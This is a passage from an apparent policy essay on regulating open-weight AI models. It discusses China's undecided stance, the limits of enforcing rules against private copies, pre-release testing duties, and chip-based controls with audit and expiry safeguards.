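In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the Chinese government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Because it let them publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that officials didn't consider the risk of those releases unacceptable.

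China also gains from open release, which brings Chinese technology into companies around the world, helps young AI companies attract investors and staff, and pressures US rivals to lower their prices.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors online activity closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. His article appeared on 17 August, before the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than the models he discusses. DeepSeek's December policy, which requires separate approval to publish weights, fits the framework's approach, but it is a company's own rule and not evidence that Beijing has decided to restrict releases.

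### What rules can reach, and what they might cost

Governments can enforce rules most easily against organisations that have offices, customers and something to lose, such as developers about to publish a model, large hosts and the makers of commercial applications. Enforcement is harder against someone who runs an altered copy at home, because police would have to investigate that person as they would any other criminal. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open models to malicious groups.

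This is a reason for strict duties before release, but such duties also determine who gets access to advanced AI. If only a few large companies could afford the required tests, fewer developers would publish, adding to the concentration of power that supporters of open weights fear. Exempting weaker models, as Amodei proposes, would reduce the burden on small developers but not on a startup that reaches the frontier.

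Open weights also let outsiders hold developers to account, as CAISI did when it checked Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues point out that this depends on someone having the skill, money and coordination to act on the results.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that closing access to model weights would move the problem to places that are harder to observe. It compares weights to encryption software, which governments struggled to contain. It proposes controlling the chips that run AI instead, because governments can count and inspect physical objects. But whoever controls the chips could use that power for censorship or political repression, so the paper calls for several countries to approve such controls before anyone activates them. It also calls for public logs of every action, independent audits, and powers that expire unless governments renew them.

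Less drastic rules could cover much of the commercial chain. They could require developers to give government testers the weights before publication, hosts to keep records of serious misuse, and application makers to pay for the harm their products cause. Each duty would fall on a company that can carry it out. But none would identify someone running a private copy, so the case for blocking a release is strongest when the model has abilities that could cause a catastrophe in a single use.
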